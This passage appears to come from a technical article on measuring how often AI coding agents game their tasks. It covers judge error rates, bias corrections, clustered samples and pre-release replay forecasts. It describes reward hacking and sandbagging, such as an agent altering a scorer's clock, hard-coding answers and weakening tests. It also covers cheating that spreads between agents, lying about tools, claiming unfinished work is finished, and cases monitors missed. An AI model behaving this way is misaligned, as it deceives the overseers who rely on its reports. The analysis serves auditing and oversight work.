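Among a million outputs with a gaming rate of 1 in 1,000, a judge with 83.3% recall catches 833 of the 1,000 gamed outputs. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 honest outputs, so about 8% of its flags are correct. Gabor and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of about 1% for GPT-5. They report that METR found the same recall in its own evaluation of GPT-5, but a false-positive rate of 4.6%. At that rate, the judge flags 45,954 honest outputs, and fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

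| Gaming rate | Correct flags, 1% false-positive rate | Correct flags, 4.6% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The same judge can therefore be useful on one population and overwhelm its users with false flags on another. At the 2.3% gaming rate in METR's runs, roughly 30% of such a judge's flags would be correct. Transluce's study of 8,600 real coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), also found severe misbehaviour at a rate near 2%. Even at that level, an operator who takes a judge's verdicts at face value needs to know its false-positive rate, because a false-positive rate of 1% would account for half of a reported 2%.

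The running example's monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1.9%, so only 4% of its flags are correct.

Human reviewers would need a very low false-positive rate to avoid failing honest agents. Suppose an agent never games and reviewers wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 of its outputs. The chance that 3,000 reviews produce no flags is 0.999^3,000, or 5%, so an audit that allows no cases would fail the agent 95% of the time. Any audit with a small allowance for gaming therefore needs a second review of each apparent case.

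### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If an auditor knows both error rates, simple algebra can recover the true rate from the share of outputs that the judge flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The judge flags gamed outputs at rate r and honest ones at rate f, so the flagged share q is

q = rp + f(1 − p).

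Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Suppose a judge with 83.3% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens all of the coding agent's million outputs and flags 10,820 of them. The uncorrected rate is 1.082%, nearly eleven times the true rate. The corrected rate is (0.01082 − 0.01) / (0.8333 − 0.01), or 0.0996%, which matches the agent's true total of 996 gamed outputs.

In practice the auditor has to estimate f, and the estimate is too imprecise for the correction to work. If the judge is tested on 1,000 honest outputs, a false-positive rate of 1% has a standard error (the typical size of the error from sampling) of 0.31 percentage points. That is three times the gaming rate the auditor is trying to measure, and dividing by r − f increases the error to 0.38 points. On average the judge will wrongly flag 10 of the 1,000 outputs. If it flags 9, the corrected gaming rate is 0.22%, and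 if it flags 11, the corrected rate is negative.

Adding test material improves precision only slowly. To reduce the standard error of the corrected rate to 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the true value, the auditor would need about 365,000 outputs known to be honest. About 25,000 error-free reviews of randomly sampled outputs would give the same precision. If confirming that an output is honest takes as much work as any other review, the auditor does far better to skip the correction and review a random sample directly.

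*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the problem at low rates. It used an AI classifier to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and checked the classifier on 164 pairs with known answers. The classifier correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever it labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected rate would have been negative, so the researchers set it to zero. That is reasonable for measuring common things, but an auditor of rare gaming who did the same could report zero for an agent with a real problem. It also biases the average estimate upward over many audits, because it raises the negative estimates without lowering any others.

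The formula also helps little when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge, deployed on agents that carry out transactions for customers, that caught about 20% of failure patterns. The judge raised no flags on one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That is slightly too strong, because an auditor who knows that recall is 20% per output can still use the bound 3/(rn), although it will be five times as high as for a perfect judge. The paper's 20% can't be used in this bound, however, because it is measured per failure pattern, while the flag rate is measured per turn of conversation.

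Several statistical methods can make estimates more precise when test material is limited. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) divides the human labels between positive and negative cases to give the shortest confidence interval. For rare gaming, nearly all of these labels should go to honest outputs, since a ten-point error in recall moves the corrected rate in the example by only about 0.01 points. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. Improvements of that size are too small to make an estimate usable when its standard error is almost four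 times the quantity being measured.

A safer way to use the judge is to start with the rate that reviewers find in a random sample, then adjust that rate according to whether the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of that sample than of the whole population. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes one version, PPI++, which chooses the size of the adjustment to minimise variance. It doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's error rates, but a judge with so many false positives adds little. With 83.3% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the variance falls by about 6%, equivalent to having 3,200 reviews instead of 3,000.

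The Rogan-Gladen correction also assumes that the error rates measured on the test material hold for the outputs being audited. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of an agent's honest failures and 0.5% of its honest successes. If a fifth of honest outputs are failures, the false-positive rate is 1%. If the tasks get harder one month and failures rise to 30%, the false-positive rate rises to 1.25%. An auditor who still subtracts 1% will then report a gaming rate of about 0.4%, even though the true rate is still 0.1%.

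### A cheap judge followed by an expert

Auditors usually reduce false positives by having an expert check the outputs that a cheap judge flags. In a random sample of 3,000 honest outputs, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 30 false alarms. If the expert wrongly upholds 1% of those, 0.3 remain on average. In practice the number will probably be higher, because borderline outputs that mislead a judge may also mislead an expert.

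Screening also lets the same budget cover far more outputs. If the agent is honest, 3,000 expert reviews are enough to examine every flag from about 300,000 outputs. If the experts dismiss every flag, a judge with 83.3% recall would give an upper bound on the gaming rate of about 0.0012%, or 1 in 83,000. Without the judge, 3,000 clean reviews support a bound of only 1 in 1,000.

This gain depends on r. Experts who see only flagged outputs can correct the judge's false positives, but they cannot find the gaming it missed. If the judge catches 1% of some skilful kind of gaming, the bound for that kind is 0.1%, no better than the bound from reviewing 3,000 outputs perfectly without a judge. If it catches none, the review gives no bound for that kind. The expert's misses lower recall further. If a judge has 83.3% recall and the expert recognises 90% of the gaming it passes on, their combined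 recall is 75%.

In the running example, if experts review 3,000 flagged outputs and find that about 120 are gamed, they can estimate that the whole flagged group contains roughly 660 to 940 gamed outputs. It is then reasonable to estimate that the monitor catches gaming in about 0.08% of all outputs. Estimating how much gaming it misses requires reviewing unflagged outputs as well.

EvilGenie has the same gap. Gabor and colleagues ran five AI judges, a set of hidden tests and a check for edited test files. They had a person examine whatever any of these methods flagged, but only spot-checked the rest, so the recall of 83.3% is relative to the gaming that at least one method detected. If every method missed some cases, the true recall would be lower.

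Experts can do more than confirm flags if they read the most suspicious outputs, even those below the cut-off. Anthropic tested an audit on three models that its researchers knew to be saboteurs. The automated auditor identified one by itself. A person found the evidence that exposed the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

### How well AI judges do

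The best evidence on realistic agent work comes from MALT, METR's October 2025 collection of labelled transcripts. It contains 103 runs in which a model gamed a software or research task without being told to, and 1,014 runs that people reviewed and found benign. METR gave each transcript to a language model in chunks and asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 10. With the cut-off set to allow 5% false positives, roughly as many as METR's staff could check during an evaluation, the best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

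Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program instead altered the scorer's clock so that elapsed times appeared a thousand times shorter. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a score of 0, and its explanation specifically ruled out timer tampering.

Another 8,229 MALT runs are presumed benign, but nobody reviewed them closely, and METR estimates that 6% of their labels are wrong. Measuring false positives on these runs could overstate the rate by several percentage points, because correct flags on mislabeled runs would count as errors. METR therefore calculated its results from reviewed runs only.

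Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judge caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs under the original prompt. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for assessing how common misbehaviour is, but not where an operator must catch nearly every case. Their conclusion about assessing how common misbehaviour is makes sense when it is common. But if an agent games 1 output in 1,000, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate flags about fifty times as many outputs as the agent gamed, so it is much better at gathering candidates for review than at measuring how common gaming is.

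Judges' accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of transcript. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of them. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen gamed example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one about 96% of the time. At a common cut-off, the judges' false-positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. The four strongest judges tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain long records of agents using tools, than on the other four, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The datasets differ in many other ways, including how people labelled them, so length may not be the main cause. Still, recall measured on short, self-contained examples is not a reliable estimate for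 an operator of a coding agent. EvilGenie's figure has a similar limitation, since contest problems are small and self-contained, and Gabor and colleagues note that another study found judges substantially worse on work in larger code repositories.

Honest failures are harder for a judge to classify than honest successes because, like gaming, they can leave an agent with a better score than its work deserves. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task to separate gaming from honest failure. An agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score equal to the share of its listed orders that it has marked complete. It can raise that score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Kezendirane replayed each episode to check whether the agent had done either, so the labels didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

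The main test had 60 episodes, including 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures. A small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 13 of the 14 attempts with one prompt but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. A simple program that checked for the two known tricks caught all 14 with one false alarm. The test was small and used a single artificial task, but the results suggest that an operator should write direct checks for known tricks before using a language model to look for them.

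Direct checks can't cover tricks that nobody has anticipated. In 25 further episodes, a scripted agent used one such trick, adding easy orders from outside the task to its list, which raised the share marked complete. Gemini, the more capable judge, usually described this accurately but never flagged it, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. The small judge flagged all 25 episodes, but in its explanations it accused the agent of things the agent had not done. An expert who reads only the explanation could wrongly dismiss such a flag, so experts should start from the agent's output when confirming flags.

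### Measuring recall with planted cases

The auditor can estimate recall for a particular audit by adding outputs known to be gamed to the review queue, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 25 of 30 planted cases, estimated recall is 83%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 94%. If they catch 83 of 100, the interval is narrower, from 74% to 90%. Planted cases use up reviews, so planting 100 leaves the operator with 2,900 reviews of real outputs. The auditor must exclude the planted cases when calculating the gaming rate.

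Recall measured on planted cases will often be too high. The most obvious source of planted cases is gaming that someone has already caught, which leaves out the gaming that is hardest to notice. METR found its natural examples partly through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and its monitors then scored 87% on those examples. Instructing a model to misbehave produces more examples, but METR warns that these are often obvious. Some of its models wrote in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task, and METR had to edit those remarks out. Kezendirane also cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors trained on requested gaming often fail on gaming that emerges during training.

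The way the auditor presents planted cases can also inflate recall. Reviewers who see a gamed output every few minutes will probably look harder than those who see one in a thousand. Short planted cases may also be easier to catch, since Martin and Roger (2026) found that leading AI monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of benign work. Planted cases should therefore be as long as real sessions, with gaming that is no easier to locate, and the auditor should spread them thinly through the queue.

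Planting several kinds of gaming and calculating recall for each also helps. Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 50 planted programs with hard-coded answers (96%) but only 30 of 50 that quietly weaken a test (60%), for an average recall of 78%. If the remaining 2,900 reviews find no gaming, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.11% for hard-coded answers and 0.17% for weakened tests, before allowing for the uncertainty in each recall figure. The operator can then give reviewers better tools for finding weakened tests before spending money on a larger sample.

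## Outputs that are not independent of one another

The probability of a clean audit is (1 − p)^n only if each pick has the same chance p of landing on a gamed output, whatever the earlier picks turned out to be. Drawing outputs at random from a month's log ensures this, or very nearly, even if all of the month's gaming came from one user on one afternoon. The picks are no longer independent when the auditor chooses outputs in groups, for instance by running each test task ten times or by reviewing a single day's work. Independence also fails when the claim extends to future work, because the month's tasks and users are then only a sample of those the agent will meet.

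Groups matter because outputs in the same group tend to share opportunities for gaming. An agent that finds a way past a weak grader can use it in every run that grader scores. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks that left shortcuts open, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used in scoring. Simple changes to the test environments removed 87.7% of the exploits without making the models less successful, so most of the gaming depended on the particular tasks.

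One decision by reviewers can also affect a whole group of outputs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming-contest task in which the agent, in many runs, wrongly assumed it had access to the answers and tried to write code to read them. METR chose to count this borderline behavior as reward hacking even though there were no answers to read, and that decision determined the label for all of those runs.

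### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how similar the outcomes within a group are. Take two runs of the same task, and let c be the chance that the second is gamed if the first is. Then

ρ = (c − p) / (1 − p).

If runs are independent, c equals p and ρ is 0. If the agent games either every run of a task or none, c and ρ are both 1. When gaming is rare, p is so small that ρ is nearly equal to c. A ρ of 0.5 therefore means that an agent caught gaming a task has about an even chance of gaming it on another run.

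Suppose the auditor reviews m runs of each task. Compared with the same number of independent runs, the variance of the estimated gaming rate is larger by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 is a run's own variance, and each of the other m − 1 runs of the task adds ρ because it is correlated with that run. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent reviews that would give an equally precise estimate.

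If the coding agent's operator uses the 3,000 reviews on 300 tasks with 10 runs each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The reviews then count as about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean audit rises from 0.10% to 0.55%. The table shows other values of ρ, all with 10 runs per task.

| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size | Upper bound after 3,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
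|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 5,700 |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 16,500 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |

Adding runs to the same tasks soon helps very little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, however large m becomes. Here that limit is 600.

For a clean audit of a rarely gaming agent, the design effect gives only an approximate bound, because it describes variance, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no cases. The approximation is conservative. Suppose two agents both have a ρ of 0.5. One can game only a few tasks, and does so in half of its runs on those tasks. Its bound is 0.50%. The other does half of its gaming in tasks where it games every run, and scatters the rest thinly over all tasks. An audit is much more likely to find the scattered cases, so this agent's bound is 0.18%. An auditor who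 knows only ρ can't tell these agents apart, and should report the design-effect bound of 0.55%.

A clean audit also gives no estimate of ρ, since it contains no gamed runs to compare. The auditor can estimate ρ by rerunning tasks in which reviewers confirmed gaming in earlier audits and counting how often the agent games them again. Without such data, the auditor can safely count tasks instead of runs, which gives an upper limit of 1.0% on the gaming rate for 300 clean tasks. This limit holds for any ρ because the chance of at least one gamed run in ten on a task is at least as high as the chance that a single run is gamed, so a limit on the share of tasks that show gaming is also a limit on the gaming rate.

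The fallback can give a loose bound when there are few tasks. NIST searched repeated runs of 40 Cybench tasks for cases where a model had found the solution online, and identified three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for any other model. For a model with no cases in 40 tasks, the upper bound is 7.2%, no matter how many times it attempted each task.

The tasks must also be independent of each other. If 300 tasks share 12 graders and the loopholes are in the graders, the auditor has only 12 independent groups, and a clean audit gives an upper bound of 22%.

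### What clustering does to a published score

In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% on Gray Swan's reward-hacking tracker, meaning that the agent cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If each scenario has one variant, there were 125 runs, and 0.8% is exactly one gamed run. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, which isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so the true number of runs may be different. One gamed run in 125 is still a reasonable basis for seeing how much clustering matters.

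If the 125 runs were independent, the exact two-sided 95% interval (the Clopper-Pearson method again) would run from 0.02% to 4.4%. The one-sided upper bound depends heavily on what the auditor treats as independent:

| Assumption | Upper bound with one gamed run |
|---|---|
| 125 independent runs | 3.7% |
| ρ = 0.5 within scenarios, about 42 effective runs | about 8% |
| 25 independent scenarios, any correlation within them | 18% |
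| 11 independent environments, any correlation within them | 36% |

The second row comes from dividing both the number of cases and the number of runs by the design effect, which is 3 for five runs per scenario. The last two rows allow for the worst possible correlation, which is probably too pessimistic here. If only one run was gamed, the other four runs of that scenario were honest, so the agent can't have been gaming either every run of a scenario or none.

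Faisal also gives Gray Swan's interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8% around a score of 4.1%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval of that width. If the benchmark has 125 runs per model, either this model's gaming was hardly clustered or the interval was calculated without allowing for clustering.

Analysts often handle clusters by resampling them. Here, that would mean repeatedly drawing 25 scenarios at random from the original 25, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies. With a single gamed run, the upper end of the 95% interval would be 2.4%. That is too low, because no resample can contain a loophole that is missing from the original scenarios.

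The order at the top of the ranking is therefore much less certain than it looks from the scores. Scores of 0.8% and 4.1% correspond to about one and five gamed runs in 125. Even if all the runs were independent, two models that game equally often would split six gamed runs at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. The gap between 0.8% and the 62.8% scored by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranks last, is far too large for clustering to explain.

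The analysis above assumes that the reader wants to know about scenarios like these 25, not just the 25 themselves. If only these 25 matter, they are not a sample, so the repeated runs count in full and 3.7% is about right. Even the widest bound in the table may be too narrow for an operator whose agents do quite different work, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from anyone's traffic.

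### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can read each other's work may produce gamed outputs in bursts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents were given programming problems with one faulty test and told not to write code specially to pass it. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. In most conditions, this record labelled each submission accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests.

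Of the agents that saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With a single accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents did, up from 17%. Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

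Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first of two problems, where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time otherwise. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, counting each agent once per round. An auditor who had reviewed only the second problem would have had enough clean reviews to rule out a cheating rate of 1 in 1,000 under the formula for independent outputs.

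These experiments are good evidence that bursts can happen, but weak evidence of how often they do, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task had a faulty test, which is unusual in real work. The models also behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. Operators have more reason to expect bursts if their agents share a code repository or a memory.

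Suppose the coding agent produces 1,000 gamed outputs a month in 20 bursts of 50, each within a single day. A random sample of 3,000 outputs from the whole month has a 5% chance of containing no gamed outputs. But if the auditor picks one day at random and reviews 3,000 of its outputs, the chance is about 51%, because roughly half the days have no burst. Bursts also make the next month's total harder to predict. If they start at random at the same average rate, the total could easily be anywhere from 550 to 1,450, whereas with isolated cases it would usually be between 940 and 1,060.

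### Spreading the sample

For logged outputs, the simplest protection is to sample from the whole period. To guarantee an even spread, an auditor can sort the month's outputs by day, then by user, then by type of task, and take every 333rd output from a random starting point. This produces about 3,000 outputs to review, covers each day and each heavy user roughly in proportion to their output, and gives every output the same chance of selection.

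A user who runs an automated job may produce a fifth of the month's outputs and so take up 600 of the reviews. That is appropriate for estimating the share of outputs that are gamed, but repetitive for anyone looking for new kinds of gaming. The auditor can limit reviews per user or per task, but this changes the chances of selection, so the estimated rate needs sampling weights, which restore each output's true share.

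A test sample should cover many tasks and graders and a range of difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with exploit rates near zero on standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants, so an audit that uses only easy tasks could miss gaming on hard ones. Covering many calendar days matters less for tests than for logs, unless the model, its tools or its shared memory changes during testing.

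Repeated runs of one task are worth buying when new tasks are expensive. If preparing a task costs as much as k reviews, the most efficient number of runs per task is approximately

m = √(k(1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose preparing a realistic task costs as much as nine reviews, ρ is 0.5, and the total budget is worth 3,000 reviews. The formula gives three runs per task. The budget then covers 250 tasks, and their 750 runs have an effective sample size of 375. The effective sample size would be 300 with one run per task and about 287 with ten. If ρ were 0.1, nine runs per task would be best. When tasks cost nothing to prepare, as with logged outputs, the auditor should review one output per task until no new tasks remain.

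Repeats are also useful for comparisons. In most of Vaid's experiments, six agents worked on each of 14 problems in every condition, and the main tests compared agents working on the same problem. This largely cancels out differences between problems, so the repeats help to show what the condition changed, although 14 problems are still a small sample of programming work. An auditor comparing two versions of an agent can likewise give both the same tasks.

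After reviewers confirm a gamed output, rerunning its task 10 or 20 times helps the operator decide what to fix. If the agent games nearly every run, the loophole is probably easy to find, and repairing the grader will remove a group of cases. If it games only one run in 20, a single clean rerun after the repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because 19 out of 20 runs were clean before it.

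## Estimating rates before release by replaying conversations

Before release, a new version of a model has no traffic for an auditor to sample at random. Test tasks are a poor substitute, since models can game them thousands of times as often as they game ordinary work. Williams and colleagues instead replayed old conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, picked user messages uniformly at random, and kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automatic judge (GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour) marked the replies that contained misbehaviour, and the share it marked was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on real traffic to check the forecast.

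Statistically, this is a simple random sample, and it can be very large because people don't have to read most of it. The judge's errors affect both the forecast and the later measurement, so an accurate forecast shows only that the researchers predicted the judge's count. For rare, narrowly defined behaviours, however, false positives must be rare too. If a judge marks 1.7 replies in 100,000, at most 1.7 in 100,000 are false positives, far below the 1% to 5% rate typical of judges that look for reward gaming in general.

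### Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed

The judge's prompts covered 20 known behaviours. A new model may also misbehave in new ways, so the researchers ran an automated search for misbehaviour outside that list. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would reach a threshold rate in it.

The threshold assumes at most 10 new kinds, each sure to be noticed if it appears at least 10 times. Splitting the 5% chance of missing any of them equally leaves 0.5% for each kind. If K is the number of times a kind appears, the threshold is the lowest true rate at which

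P(K < 10) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005.

This holds once the expected number of appearances reaches 20.0. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold is 20.0/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. Splitting the error this way is safe even if several kinds tend to occur together, because the chance of missing at least one can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

For a single known behaviour and a judge that never misses it, the rule of three gives 3/700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000, which is nearly seven times lower. The table separates the two causes of the difference, with all thresholds per 100,000 conversations.

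| New kinds allowed for | If the search notices the first appearance | If it needs ten appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 3.39 |

Requiring ten appearances raises the threshold about 5.2 times, while allowing for ten kinds instead of one raises it by only another 27%. Splitting the error among more behaviours generally raises the threshold slowly. When one appearance is enough, the numerator for M behaviours is ln(M/0.05). An auditor who wants upper bounds on 20 known behaviours to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence should therefore use 5.99/n for each clean result, twice the usual 3/n.

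The allowance for ten appearances is sensible because a search for something nobody has described will probably miss isolated cases. It is also less demanding than it looks, because the threshold would be almost the same if the search had an independent 26% chance of detecting each appearance and needed to detect only one. The main danger is a kind of misbehaviour that the search can't detect at all, since a larger sample wouldn't help. Williams and colleagues have only one test of this, a retrospective one on a fairly common behaviour, and they call it limited evidence.

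The search found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic. If the assumptions hold, each undiscovered kind occurs at a rate below 2.86 per 100,000, but their combined rate could be higher. Ten kinds just under the threshold would add up to almost 29 per 100,000.

With the coding agent's 3,000 reviews, the same rule gives a threshold of about 0.67%, or 1 in 150. A person reviewing carefully should recognise a new trick the first time it appears, which lowers the threshold to 0.18%, still nearly twice the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000.

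### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking (passing off arithmetic as a web search) is the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic across the four GPT-5 releases they studied. It appeared with GPT-5.1. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI tracks what seems to be the same behaviour under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name hints at a motive, but Williams and colleagues don't give a cause.

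OpenAI later replayed older conversations, with GPT-5.1 writing new replies, and found that its automated search would have caught calculator hacking before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that replay can reveal misbehaviour the old model never showed, because the new model writes the replies. The paper also reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour measured, which made it a fairly easy test for the search.

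The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The rate in GPT-5.2's real traffic had been 11.0 per 100,000. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by 85% to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate more than tripled to 35.2.

Random sampling variation can't explain an error this large. The estimate was based on about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so the estimated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to roughly three cases. The exact 95% interval for three cases is about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. At the observed rate, the sample should have contained about 70 cases.

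To find the source of their errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and conversations are the same as in real use, so any large difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment. Comparing replays of GPT-5.2's conversations with replays of GPT-5.4's shows how much the change in conversations matters. They found that with a perfect environment, their largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Since the two errors multiply, the environment must account for at least an eightfold error within the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

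They suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users, a problem they have since corrected. A simulated browser tool may not respond as the real one does, but a behaviour's dependence on tools doesn't by itself make the forecast bad. The same simulation forecast lying about tools very well, at 198.2 per 100,000 against 206.8 observed.

A larger sample would not have reduced this bias. An auditor with a large automated sample would probably gain more from checking that the simulation resembles real use than from enlarging the sample.

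### How good the other forecasts were

The table compares five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the rates observed before and after release, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
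| Claiming unfinished work is finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

Across all releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which is quite good for behaviours this rare. The method also did better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the existing tests did so in 7.

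But Williams and colleagues also registered a comparison between replay and a much simpler forecast, that each behaviour's rate will stay the same as in the previous model. Replay was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The analysis had favoured replay, though not significantly, until the researchers corrected one GPT-5.2 rate from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000. Calculator hacking made replay's average much worse, but even without it, replay would have scored slightly worse than the simpler forecast.

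The researchers explain the result partly by the stability of most rates between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. An operator doesn't know before release which rates will change, but can see how far a forecast is from the old rate. By the published figures, eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from the old rate by at least a factor of 1.5, and five of them were right about the direction. The other three (calculator hacking, false facts and harassment) predicted an improvement, but the behaviour became more common. Eight is a small number, but these errors give an operator reason to be wary of a replay that shows a known problem going away.

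The researchers also made these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, using an improved simulation, but finalized them before looking at the real rates. OpenAI's system card had estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the 63.4 that the researchers observed.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on which conversations are replayed. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions, but Williams and colleagues still suggest replaying the most recent traffic. Auditors outside the company have to use older public conversations. With 100,000 of these, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold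 for recent private traffic.

### Replaying a coding agent's work

Coding agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or edit files, and those files may have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm the audit is meant to predict.

To avoid this problem, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. The simulator had access to the original session and could run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool calls, and read from network services without changing them. A GPT-5.4 judge was then shown a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly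 picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is encouraging, but a judge can miss a difference that still affects how often an agent games its task. Comparing rates is a more direct test. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's Codex sessions with GPT-5.4, OpenAI described the misbehaviour rates as just about within the error bars of the real ones. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, so the result may not hold for messier work.

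An operator can run this check before releasing anything, by replaying the current agent's sessions with that same agent and comparing the simulated gaming rate with the known one. If the real rate is 1 in 1,000 and the simulation lowers it eightfold, the operator needs roughly 11,500 reviews of real outputs and as many of simulated ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than careful review alone can cover, so the operator would need an automatic judge, ideally one that looks for specific known tricks.

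### Models that suspect a test

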